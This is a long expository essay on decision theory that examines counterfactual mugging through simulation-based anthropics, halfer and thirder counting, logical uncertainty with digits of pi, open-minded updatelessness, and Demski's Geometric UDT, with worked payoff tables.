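*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent with equal credence in being real and being simulated expects taking only the opaque box to be worth $499,500 more than taking both (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000). The paper contrasts this with approaches like functional decision theory, in which one decision determines both the act and the prediction. In the CDT account, the real agent controls only its act and the simulated copy controls only the prediction, and the agent has to consider both because it doesn't know which it is.

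The argument makes three assumptions that can be challenged: that the copy has your experiences, that you divide your credence between being the copy and being the original, and that the copy values money paid to the person outside.

### Whether Omega has to simulate anyone

*Counterfactual Mugging* doesn't specify how Omega predicts whether you would pay. If Omega proves a theorem about your decision procedure instead of simulating you, only the real you is ever told that the coin landed tails.

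An agent that is unsure how Omega makes its prediction can still have reason to pay. Let c be its probability that Omega uses a simulation with experiences like its own. When it hears "tails", its credence that it is the simulation is c/(1 + c), and at Nesov's stakes paying is worth (10,000c − 100)/(1 + c) dollars. It should pay if c is above 1%. At c = 1%, its credence in heads is 1/101, the familiar break-even point.

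An agent that knows there is no simulation refuses to pay, even though each policy earns the same as it would if there were one. Someone who thinks we should pay Omega because payers do better on average will find this unsatisfying, because it makes the answer depend on how Omega makes its prediction.

A perfect predictor may have to run something equivalent to you. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) mentions that Scott Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete" for this reason, borrowing a term from complexity theory. But paying is already the better policy when Omega is right slightly more than half the time, and a friend who knows your habits could predict you that well without creating another person.

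Cooper and colleagues consider a bolder reply, that you should identify with the prediction even if it isn't a literal simulation. Perhaps only a thing's behavior should determine whether it might be you, and an accurate prediction behaves exactly as you do. They then ask how much such beliefs can change what a CDT agent does.

In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with her memory wiped in between, and her chance of cooperating is a cubic function of Dorothea's. The same function would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so on this model Dorothea should be 6/7 confident that she is a simulation run by her sister.

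This gives CDT the right information about how the sisters' choices are related, but it's hard to accept as a belief about where Dorothea is, because her sister merely reasons as she does. Applying the method to an Omega that proves theorems would also lead you to pay, but you would no longer be relying on the ordinary thought that you can't tell a good simulation from reality. Cooper and colleagues also find that in some cases where the prediction jumps as the agent's chance of acting changes, no reasonable beliefs about the agent's location make CDT agree with the best plan.

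CDT and EDT agents can also disagree about which simulations matter. Suppose Omega predicts without simulating you, but on heads a penniless friend, who has no contact with Omega, simulates you being told "tails" and asked for $100. A CDT agent values paying at −$50, because if it is the friend's copy, its answer doesn't affect the payout. An EDT agent values paying at $4,950, because if it is the friend's copy, its paying is evidence that Omega predicted payment. The EDT agent pays only because of the friend's simulation. Without it, the agent would be certain of tails and refuse.

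### What the copy wants

If you are the copy, you will probably stop existing soon after you answer, and Omega will pay somebody else. *When to take one box, when to take two* raises the same issue for Newcomb's problem. If you care only about your own fate, you should decide as though you were real, because you can't affect your fate if you are simulated. In the mugging, you would then see a 50% chance of losing $100 and nothing to gain, so you would refuse.

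Suppose instead that the copy values a dollar for the person outside at v times a dollar for itself. Paying is then worth 5,000v − 50 dollars, so the agent pays if v is above 0.01. At these stakes, the agent needs only a little concern for the person outside, just as Wei Dai's partly updateless agent needed only a little concern for the lost branch.

A selfish agent might have that concern if "what is best for me" means what is best for anyone with its identity. The copy shares your whole history up to a few seconds ago, and a few seconds seem too short to make it a stranger. But few people would agree to be thrown into the sun, even if they were promised a perfect simulation of themselves afterward. They seem to value being physically or causally continuous with the person who benefits, and you and the copy aren't.

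Even so, the copy's concern for the original is easier to justify than an updateless agent's concern for the other branch. If you are the copy, the coin landed heads and the person who will get the $10,000 exists, so you can pay for that person's sake without caring about unreal branches. If the money would go to famine relief, the copy and the original could want the same thing without caring about each other.

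However, the agent's choice agrees with its plan only while it doubts that it is real. If it pays and still exists an hour later, $100 poorer, it has good evidence that it was not the simulation. By then it has ruled out heads and would prefer to have the $100 back.

### Two simulations and a bad bet

With one simulation, an agent that divides its credence equally between being the real copy and being the simulated one values paying as much as it did when planning before the toss, but this result depends on the number of copies.

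Suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails and on heads pays only $100, but runs two simulations of you instead of one. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50, so you should plan to refuse. Now you hear "tails". You could be the real person or either of the copies. If you give each possibility a credence of 1/3, your credence in being simulated is 2/3, and as an EDT agent you value paying at

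2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

So you pay, and if you play often you lose 50 cents a game on average. Omega can make the error as large as it likes by running more copies. With 1,000 copies, you would pay $100 on tails for any prize on heads of more than 10 cents. This differs from the problem Fallenstein found with the button, because your answer doesn't change how many copies exist.

The agent counts the copies twice. It first raises its credence in heads to 2/3 because two of the three hearers are in that branch. It then treats its own answer as bringing in the whole $100 because the other copy will answer the same way, but two copies can't each be responsible for the whole of one payment.

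The agent could avoid the double counting in two ways. It could keep its credence in heads at 1/2, however many copies there are, or it could keep the credence of 2/3 and count only the part of the reward that its own answer causes. If Omega picks one of the two simulated answers at random and acts on it, each copy causes an expected $50. The table compares the options and adds a second deal in which Omega asks for $100 and pays $150, so that paying is the better plan.

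| How the agent values paying, with two simulations | Asks $101, pays $100 | Asks $100, pays $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, before the toss | −$0.50 | $25.00 |
| EDT, credence 2/3 in heads | $33.00 | $66.67 |
| EDT, credence 1/2 in heads | −$0.50 | $25.00 |
| CDT, credence 2/3 in heads | −$0.33 | $16.67 |
| CDT, credence 1/2 in heads | −$25.50 | −$12.50 |

EDT gives the right answer in both deals with a credence of 1/2, and CDT does so with a credence of 2/3. An EDT agent with a credence of 2/3 pays when it shouldn't, and a CDT agent with a credence of 1/2 refuses when it should pay.

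These two ways of counting are familiar from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands tails and twice if it lands heads, and erase her memory of the first waking before the second. (This reverses the usual roles of heads and tails to match the simulations.) Halfers think she should give each side a credence of 1/2 on waking, because she knew she would wake at least once either way. Thirders divide her credence equally between the three possible wakings, so they give heads a credence of 2/3.

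In the mugging, halfers and thirders disagree only if more than one hearer of "tails" can exist on the same side of the coin. Cooper and colleagues model a Newcomb predictor with 75% accuracy as one that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. Thirders put the chance of being simulated at 1/3 and halfers at 1/4. They disagree because a simulated copy always shares its world with a real agent facing the boxes. If Omega used the same method on heads in the mugging, the chance would be 1/3 for both, and paying would be worth about $3,267.

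In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer (2017) shows that a CDT agent with thirder credences always maximises its expected payout, as judged from the start, in what he calls additive games, roughly those in which the payoffs of separate choices add up. A CDT agent with halfer credences sometimes doesn't. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies two similar pairings, CDT with a general form of thirding and EDT with a general form of halving.

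Even the right pairing, CDT with thirding, doesn't guarantee the best plan. Suppose Omega pays the $100 only if both copies agree to hand over $101. A CDT thirder that expects the other copy to agree values paying at $33, so it pays, and the other copy pays by the same reasoning. If it expects the other copy to refuse, it refuses too. Both outcomes are stable, but only refusing is best before the toss. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that the stable choices for CDT with thirding are exactly those that satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for a maximum that a choice can pass without being the best overall. An agent that compares whole policies avoids this problem.

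Conitzer warns against drawing conclusions about belief from games like these, because an odd choice can have causes other than the agent's credences. The warning applies to reading the table as evidence that EDT agents should be halfers and CDT agents thirders.

### Staying sure that you are the original

The simulation argument also fails if you have good reason to be confident that you aren't the copy. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues for this kind of confidence using a case he calls Vat. On Monday you decide to build a duplicate of your brain and keep it in a vat. On Friday you switch it on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. Many philosophers would say that your evidence now favors neither being the person nor being the brain, so your credence in each should be about 1/2.

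Schwarz thinks you should remain confident that you are the person. On Monday you had no doubt about it and knew everything that was going to happen. He argues that if you learn only what you expected to learn, you have no reason to change your mind. Doubt would also make your beliefs less accurate, as you could have foreseen, because you would no longer know where you were born or whether you had gone to school.

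He adds a betting argument, which works best if the duplication includes your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you aren't sure you are the person who went to school, so you sell the ticket back for $0.60, a certain loss of $0.30.

His last argument is about self-deception. If you were afraid that a lump in your neck was cancer, you could have someone make 100 copies of you whose lumps were all harmless. If you then divided your credence equally between being the original and being each copy, you would be confident that your own lump was harmless, which is absurd.

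Schwarz doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, so applying his view to it is an inference. Before the toss, you are sure that you are an ordinary person, and you know that Omega will run a copy of you if the coin lands heads. If you should remain sure that you are the original, then you learn how the coin landed when you hear "tails". Your credence in heads drops to zero, and you lose the doubt that gave you a reason to pay. The copy would reason the same way and be wrong, and Omega would correctly predict that you would refuse.

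The inference has a weak point because, as Schwarz says in a note, his argument about Vat requires that the duplicate not count as "you". He grants that this isn't obvious. When a machine splits one body into several, he treats the people who emerge as continuations of the person who went in, at least for deciding what they should believe. To make the brain in the vat less like a continuation of you, he suggests randomly changing copies of somebody else's brain until one happens to match yours. Omega's simulation starts from a scan of you, so it more plausibly continues your earlier beliefs than that brain does.

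Schwarz's betting argument also doesn't apply well to the mugging. Doubting that you are the original loses you 30 cents in his example, but in the mugging that doubt leads you to pay, and an agent without it gives up $4,950 on average. The arguments from accuracy and expected news don't depend on who profits, so the case for staying confident that you are the original rests on them.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

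In *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), whose argument against dynamic consistency we discussed earlier, defends double-counting agents, which follow EDT and also let the number of observers affect their beliefs. He discusses two rules for forming these beliefs. The self-indication assumption, which is the thirder's rule, favours a possible world in proportion to how many observers in it have your evidence. A version of the self-sampling assumption favours it in proportion to the share of its observers who have your evidence.

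Critics object that such agents accept sets of bets that are sure to lose. In an example DiGiovanni takes from Briggs (2010), Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands heads and once if it lands tails. Before she falls asleep, she is offered a bet that wins $15.20 on tails and loses $14.90 on heads. Each time she wakes, she is offered another that loses $19.90 on tails and wins $5.10 on heads. (These amounts assume a value for a small bonus that DiGiovanni leaves as a variable.) The first bet is worth $0.15 to her. When she wakes, she has a credence of 2/3 in heads and knows that she would answer the same way both times, so she values accepting the second bet at about $0.17. If she accepts every bet, she loses $4.70 whichever way the coin lands.

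DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself before the experiment, she will commit to taking only the first bet, so nobody can exploit her. If she can't, then on waking she believes that heads is more likely, and he sees no reason for her to turn down a bet that is good given that belief. He compares this to the claim that an agent able to commit to a policy for counterfactual mugging should pay, while one "born into" the problem shouldn't. He sees no appeal in deciding as if the coin hadn't landed, because the world in which it landed the other way doesn't exist.

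The comparison fits an agent that is certain of tails. But if Omega simulates, the rules DiGiovanni defends imply that even an agent born into the problem should pay. With one simulation, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 under the self-indication assumption. The self-sampling rule would lower it to 1/3 if you and the copy were the only observers, because on heads only one of the two hears "tails", but paying would still have an expected value of about $3,267. Under the self-indication assumption, an EDT agent that cares about the person outside would also pay $101 in the game with two simulations. DiGiovanni could give the same defence as for Beauty's second bet, that the sure or average loss belongs to a point of view the agent no longer has.

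He also argues that halving doesn't reliably fix EDT. Suppose ten people are in separate rooms. God gives one of them a red jacket if a coin lands heads and all ten red jackets if it lands tails, then offers everyone in red a deal that pays $6 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the toss, accepting is worth 0.05 × $6 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.20 to each person. Someone who sees a red jacket and still assigns heads a probability of 1/2 values the deal at $2.50. They could still refuse out of concern for the nine others who would lose money on tails, but an agent that cares only about itself, or doubts that the others will choose as it does, accepts. So halving leads EDT agents to follow the best plan only if they have suitable values and sufficiently similar copies.

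DiGiovanni's more basic objection is to choosing beliefs for their effect on one's bets. If followers of EDT should be halvers and followers of CDT should be thirders, then someone undecided between the theories would have to change their credence about the coin whenever they changed their mind about how to act. Their credence would also depend on how selfish they were. This is a good objection to anyone who picks a counting rule because it leads the agent to pay Omega. A credence chosen that way can reproduce the plan made before the toss, but it can't be an independent reason to follow that plan.

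In the comments, Dai replied that if agents act on their incentive to rewrite themselves, most agents at most times will be updateless. He found it strange that the correct way to form beliefs should be so rare. DiGiovanni answered that those agents refuse to update because a predecessor bound them, and nobody has bound him. He agrees that an agent should make itself updateless if it expects to benefit, but only relative to the prior it holds when it makes the change.

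## Which prior the agent should plan from

UDT, cohesive decision theory and the infra-Bayesian update all evaluate a choice from some earlier standpoint. So far that standpoint has been just before the toss, when the agent knew the rules of Omega's game but not how the coin would land. The agent could also plan from a time before it had heard of Omega, or before it had done any arithmetic, and not all of these standpoints favour paying.

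### A being that rewards refusers

A comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduces No-mega, which is as trustworthy as Omega but never asks for anything. No-mega predicts whether you would have paid if Omega had asked you for $100, and it gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing otherwise. The commenter then imagines a box labeled with a number p. When you open the box, No-mega comes out with probability p. Otherwise Omega comes out and plays the usual game with a fair coin.

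Let p be the probability that you are facing No-mega. Before you open the box, a policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below 99/299, or about 0.33. If the two beings are equally likely, refusing is better, because No-mega always rewards refusers while Omega rewards payers only on heads.

Suppose p is 0.5, and Omega comes out and announces that the coin landed tails.

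| Standpoint | Value of paying on tails | Value of refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the box opens | $2,475 | $5,000 | Refuse |
| After Omega appears, before the result | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| After "tails" | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

Only the middle standpoint, which takes Omega's appearance as settled but treats the coin as open, favours paying. One commenter defended this by saying that once Omega has appeared, there is almost no chance of meeting No-mega. Another objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on Omega's appearance either. Nesov's problem description includes Omega's existence, so the middle standpoint is the natural one to use there, but an agent that has to find out for itself which problem it faces has no such description to rely on.

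Nesov replied that you commit to paying only in "exactly the situation I described", not to giving $100 to anyone who asks. This protects a payer from swindlers, but it gives less protection from No-mega, whose prize depends on what you would do in exactly that situation. Yudkowsky pointed out that it matters what No-mega assumes you know. If No-mega predicts the choice of someone who has read the number on the box, you can refuse when the number is above 0.33 and still pay when there is no box. If it predicts the choice of someone who has never heard of No-mega, your answer to Nesov's original problem decides whether you get the prize, and a more specific policy can't separate the two cases.

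Commenters noted that one could just as easily imagine the opposite of No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to everyone who would have paid Omega. If the two are equally likely, their prizes cancel and the agent can decide based on Omega's game alone. But the agent then needs a prior that makes them equally likely, and Nesov's problem doesn't specify one.

### When a digit of pi replaces the coin

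In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin with a fact of arithmetic, so no physical event could have gone the other way. Omega tells you that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks you for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit assigns a probability of 0.5 to each parity and values the policy of paying at $4,950.

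It is also less clear what Omega should predict. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails". With a digit, the agent could calculate it and pay only if it is odd. If the digit is odd and Omega just runs the program, the program pays, so Omega hands over $10,000. If the digit is even, the program keeps its $100. This agent would expect $5,000 because it could win the $10,000 without risking the $100, which the original deal didn't allow.

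Nesov's Omega prevents this by finding where the program computes the digit's parity, replacing the result with "even", and running the altered program. This version does not pay, so its owner gets nothing when the digit is odd.

A commenter asked whether Nesov would still pay if Omega used the number 0 instead of the digit of pi. The commenter later decided that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if 1 were even, because it depends on the details of Omega's surgery, and that an agent that knew those details could rewrite itself to get the result Omega rewards. Nesov replied that the parity of a remote digit enters an agent's reasoning at one identifiable point, whereas the parity of 1 affects so much else that changing it would be hard. He thought the two cases differed only in degree.

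The surgery also brings back the argument from simulation. An agent that calculates that the digit is even can't tell whether it really is or Omega has altered the agent's program. It therefore has an ordinary reason to pay, even if it is convinced that pi could not have been different. Only an agent that knows nobody has tampered with it has to plan as if the digit could still be odd.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives an argument for planning that way. An AI that can't yet calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will deal with Omega later, with as much computing power as the program needs. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. This is equivalent to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI thinks the two are equally likely, it accepts, so it writes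 a program that pays even when the program can prove that the digit is even. If the AI and the program are the same agent at two times, the agent can be consistent only if it still pays once the answer is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. It would need a fixed "logical prior" that sets how much it cares about mathematical possibilities, including those that turn out to be impossible.

Commenters on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objected, among other things, that the question "what would you have done if you had verified that the digit was even?" has no answer when the digit is odd, because verification would have shown that it was odd. When the digit is odd, both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are provable, since anything follows from a falsehood. A proposed solution is that Omega could go by whichever statement has the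 shorter proof. That works if the agent is simple and the digit is hard to calculate, but if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, Omega may learn nothing about the agent from the comparison.

One commenter accepted this limit. If Omega had used a fact as simple as 1 = 1, the earlier self would have known the answer and would never have agreed to the bet. So the case for paying depends on how much the earlier self could work out. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), a "stupid" agent that can't compute the outcome should agree to pay.

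Another commenter distinguished learning the result of a coin flip from learning a digit of pi. An updateless agent that hears "tails" learns which of its possible worlds it is in, whereas one that learns a digit of pi learns something about all of those worlds, which may change the value of every policy it was considering. The commenter thought the agent probably shouldn't pay in the pi case.

Building the required ignorance into a prior is also hard. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about everything that follows from the axioms, so a prior that assigns the axioms probability 1 can't give the millionth digit of pi a 50% chance of being odd. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a related obstacle for universal inductors, which are prediction methods that give more weight to sequences with short descriptions. The digits of pi have a short description,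 while a sequence that follows pi for a long way and then departs from it has a long one. A powerful inductor's probabilities therefore already reflect the digits, even if nobody has taught it arithmetic. An agent that planned from those probabilities would know that the digit was even and refuse to pay. Keeping the earlier self ignorant would require limiting how long it can think, and there is no obvious place to set the limit. Similar results prompted *Doubts about Updatelessness*, which questions whether complete updatelessness is achievable.

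Scott Garrabrant explains the contrast with the coin in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the usual models, an agent starts out knowing all of mathematics and learns only physical facts. It never becomes more capable than it was at the start, so it can choose a complete policy and leave its later selves to look up what to do. When the agent also learns mathematics, its later selves become more capable than the one making the plan. The earlier self can't list everything they might prove, so it has to hand control to a program it doesn't fully understand. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI more powerful than themselves.

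A comment on Abram Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) suggests that the agent should keep its prior about physics but update on what it learns about logic. It would then pay Omega when the bet depended on a coin, but refuse when the bet depended on a digit of pi that it had since learned. This gives up consistency in the logical case, where the earlier self least understood what it was agreeing to.

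### Situations the earlier self had not imagined

Someone who first hears of Omega after the toss may never have considered such a being before. *Embedded Agency* objects that UDT "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations". An agent much smaller than its world can't do this. It has to think of new possibilities as it goes along, and its original prior gave them no probability.

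Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish two ways of being updateless when an agent thinks of a possibility it hadn't considered before. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the beginning if it had thought of the possibility then, and switches to the best policy under that prior. It is updateless relative to this new prior and doesn't condition on the events that brought the possibility to mind.

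They illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or to dare the other to swerve. Alice's opponent moves first and predicts her policy perfectly. She gets 0 if only her opponent swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent will swerve if it predicts that Alice would answer a dare with a dare, so she plans always to dare. She hasn't considered that an opponent might be crazy and dare no matter what.

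Let c be the prior probability that her opponent is crazy. Always daring is then worth −10c. Swerving whenever the opponent dares is worth −1, because both kinds of opponent will then dare. She should plan to swerve if c is above 1/10.

Now Alice sees her opponent dare, and realises that it might be crazy. If she decides that she should have given the two kinds of opponent equal probability, daring would have been worth −5, so she swerves. If she decides that c should have been 0.05, daring would have been worth −0.5, so she dares and crashes. An agent that conditioned on seeing the dare would swerve in either case. So open-minded agents can still make sacrifices for a branch they know they are not in, as long as they accept a prior under which doing so is the best policy.

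Opponents can also exploit Alice's open-mindedness. A normal opponent who foresees that she will swerve can dare her in order to make her consider that an opponent might be crazy.

| What Alice does after the dare makes her aware | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy one | Average if c = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revises her plan and swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Keeps to her plan and dares | 0 | −10 | −5 |

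Macé and colleagues consider an agent that revises its plan only when nobody could exploit the revision. In this game, such an agent would keep daring and accept an average of −5. They think this gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and prefer the agent that swerves. They leave open when an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded. It might want to if opponents found a fixed policy easier to predict.

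In the mugging, an open-minded agent that had never thought of Omega would ask what prior it should have had. If it concludes that the coin was fair and no other beings mattered, it pays. If someone then tells it about No-mega, it has to decide what p should have been, and a persuasive enough stranger might talk it out of paying. Macé and colleagues don't commit to a principle for choosing such numbers. They discuss a popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, which preserves the relative odds of the old possibilities when a new one comes up. The rule would keep heads and tails at equal odds but wouldn't determine how likely No-mega was. Critics of the rule add that a new possibility can be evidence about the relative odds of the old ones.

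### Whether the earlier self deserves trust

Kosoy allowed that a past self may have reason to trust the present self's reasoning more than its own. She had in mind agents that learn by running computations as well as by observing the world. Such an agent's beliefs about the outside world, taken alone, don't change as Bayes' rule prescribes. But the earlier self doesn't object to the changes, because it couldn't have predicted their direction.

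Demski describes this kind of trust using the reflection principle, which says that if you learned what probability your later self would give X, you should give X that probability now. You can accept the principle without knowing what your later self will believe, just as you can trust a better-informed friend's opinion before you hear it.

This alone doesn't support refusing to pay Omega. Before the toss, the agent already accepts that if its later self is sure the coin landed tails, then it did, and it still wants that later self to pay. Trusting the later self makes a difference only if that self has also learned something about which prior was worth planning from, such as whether No-mega was ever a serious possibility.

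Demski argues that agents do learn things of this kind, and that UDT prevents them from using what they learn. Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up on Earth, where it would meet Omega, and a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value conditioning for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. If their reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent refuses Omega even though it can see that it is on Earth.

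The lizards play the same role as No-mega, but their prize can be any size, so making them improbable doesn't remove their influence. Even if Lizard World had a prior probability of one in a million, a reward of about $4.95 billion would be enough to sway the agent's choice. An agent that conditions on what it observes can ignore Lizard World as soon as it sees Earth. Demski worries that agents need broad priors to learn, and that a broad prior will contain many strange worlds with strange rewards.

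Commenters on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* questioned whether this is a special problem for UDT. They argued that a Bayesian who conditions on everything might also avoid apples for life in case a god rewards this after death, and that a reasonable prior would make such gods improbable. Demski agreed that Bayesians share the problem but thought it was significantly worse for UDT. Another commenter said that worlds that punish an act might balance worlds that reward it. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still expected that imaginary worlds would often influence an agent more than its knowledge of its own branch did, unless someone designed the prior to avoid the problem.

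Martín Soto makes a similar complaint in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He shares the intuition that one should maximise expected value under the prior, and grants that this requires updatelessness. But he thinks updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would be stuck with bad priors.

In Demski's essay, an imaginary Bayesian says that UDT accepts a loss on one branch only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason taken from the prior is only as good as the prior. When we describe a decision problem, we stipulate that the coin is fair, so the prior is right by definition. Outside such problems, someone has to judge whether the prior was right. Accuracy can't be the only standard, because the most accurate prior about any coin would give probability 1 to the way it landed.

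One possible remedy is to update after a delay. An agent with the property Demski calls Eventual Learning plans from a prior updated on everything it has observed up to some cutoff, which keeps moving forward. Suppose Omega comes back every week and always uses the result of the same toss. A UDT agent pays every week forever, since each payment adds $4,950 to its policy's expected value. An agent whose cutoff is ten weeks back pays ten times and then stops. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, the same agent would always pay, because no result would be ten weeks old when the agent had to choose.

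The delay reduces what the agent spends on an increasingly remote branch, but brings back dynamic inconsistency. In the first week, the agent can foresee that it will stop paying, and by its prior each missed payment will cost it $4,950 on average. It would therefore like to stop itself from updating later. Demski, who doesn't firmly endorse Eventual Learning, replied in 2024 that nobody had proved a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport in 2025, sketches some basic results of this kind.

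A commenter on Demski's essay doubted that such results would hold without strong assumptions. When a person programs an AI, their choice is correlated mostly with the choices of other humans, but a superintelligence facing the same question a thousand years later makes a choice correlated mostly with those of other superintelligences. The person may not want the AI's decision to depend on correlations that their own decision lacks. Demski agreed that his results would probably need an assumption that rules this out.

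### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's other remedy limits how much an agent must give up in one possibility to gain in another. In an example from the 2024 essay, you have $500 and Omega will approach you five times, with a single coin toss governing all five requests. On heads, you get $10,000 for every request you would have granted on tails. You choose the number of payments that maximises the product of your final wealth on the two branches.

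| Payments on tails | Final wealth on heads | Final wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

A UDT agent with a fair prior pays all five times, but the product is highest with two payments. If the probability of heads were 1/101, the break-even value, any number of payments would give the same expected money, so paying twice would also maximise it. The agent still acts as if it had a prior, but bargaining has changed the weight of heads from 1/2 to 1/101.

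The result depends on what happens if the branches fail to agree. The product rule assumes each would then have nothing. If failing to agree instead meant refusing every request, the tails branch would start with $500 and could only lose by paying, so it would never agree. Demski recognises this and imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain that benefits both branches.

In *Geometric UDT* (2025), he turned the idea into a definite rule. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, and takes as its fallback the policy that an updating agent would follow. It then chooses the policy π with the highest product of gains over the fallback:

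Π [E(U | π, H) − E(U | fallback, H)],

where the product runs over every hypothesis H. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to divide the gains from an agreement, applied to hypotheses as if they were the negotiators. No hypothesis may do worse than it would under the fallback. A commenter noticed that the formula doesn't guarantee this by itself, because two losses multiplied together make a positive number, so the rule has to exclude losses separately.

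Suppose Lizard World has a prior probability of 1/1,000, and the lizards give $10 million to anyone whose policy is to burn $1,000 on Earth. A UDT agent on Earth burns the money, because on average the policy gains $10,000 from the lizards and costs $999. A Geometric UDT agent keeps it, because under the Earth hypothesis, burning the money would leave the agent $1,000 worse off than the fallback, with nothing in return.

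Demski's example is an AI that has to learn what people value. It starts with equal probabilities for two hypotheses, that people value puppies and that they value rainbows, and will find out within seconds which is true. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. If the value under each hypothesis depends only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, even a UDT agent does best by finding out what people value and making that, for an average of 95.

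The trouble comes from hypotheses that Demski calls "nosy neighbors", which also count what the AI would have made in the other world.

| Policy | Value if people value puppies | Value if people value rainbows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 90 | 100 | 95 |

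A UDT agent now makes rainbows even when it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies. Geometric UDT excludes that policy because it would reduce the value for the puppy hypothesis from 90 to 0. With these numbers, any change that raises the value for one hypothesis lowers it for the other, so the agent stays with the fallback and makes what people value. It scores 5 points less than the UDT agent on average by its original prior, which Demski calls its honest prior. If we raise the probability of puppies from 1/2 to 10/19, all four policies tie. Demski calls the prior that results from the bargain fair, because an agent using it can't ignore any hypothesis completely.

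One commenter thought the AI should always make rainbows, since they are easier to make and there is no reason to find out which world the AI is in if it doesn't matter under either hypothesis. Demski replied that the equal probabilities may describe our uncertainty about our true values, and that he wants a policy we know to be better by those values, whatever they are. His figures support the weaker claim that Geometric UDT is guaranteed to do no worse than an updating agent under any hypothesis. If people really value rainbows, Geometric UDT gets only 100, while always making rainbows gets 200. The guarantee is worth 5 points to someone who thinks the prior may be badly wrong, but not to someone who accepts it as their best judgement.

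Demski also points out that opposed hypotheses can disable the rule. If one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, no policy benefits both, so the product is never above zero. The rule then ranks the fallback equally with a policy that would benefit every other hypothesis. In a very broad prior, every hypothesis may have an opposite, which would leave no improvement acceptable to all of them. Demski suggests requiring agreement only within a coalition of hypotheses that is very likely to include the true one.

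Whether a Geometric UDT agent pays in the mugging depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis that covers both branches, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 over the fallback, so the agent pays. Adding a second hypothesis, that the coin could only have landed tails, would block the payment again. The lizards who reward refusal could block it too, because the fallback already gives them what they want.
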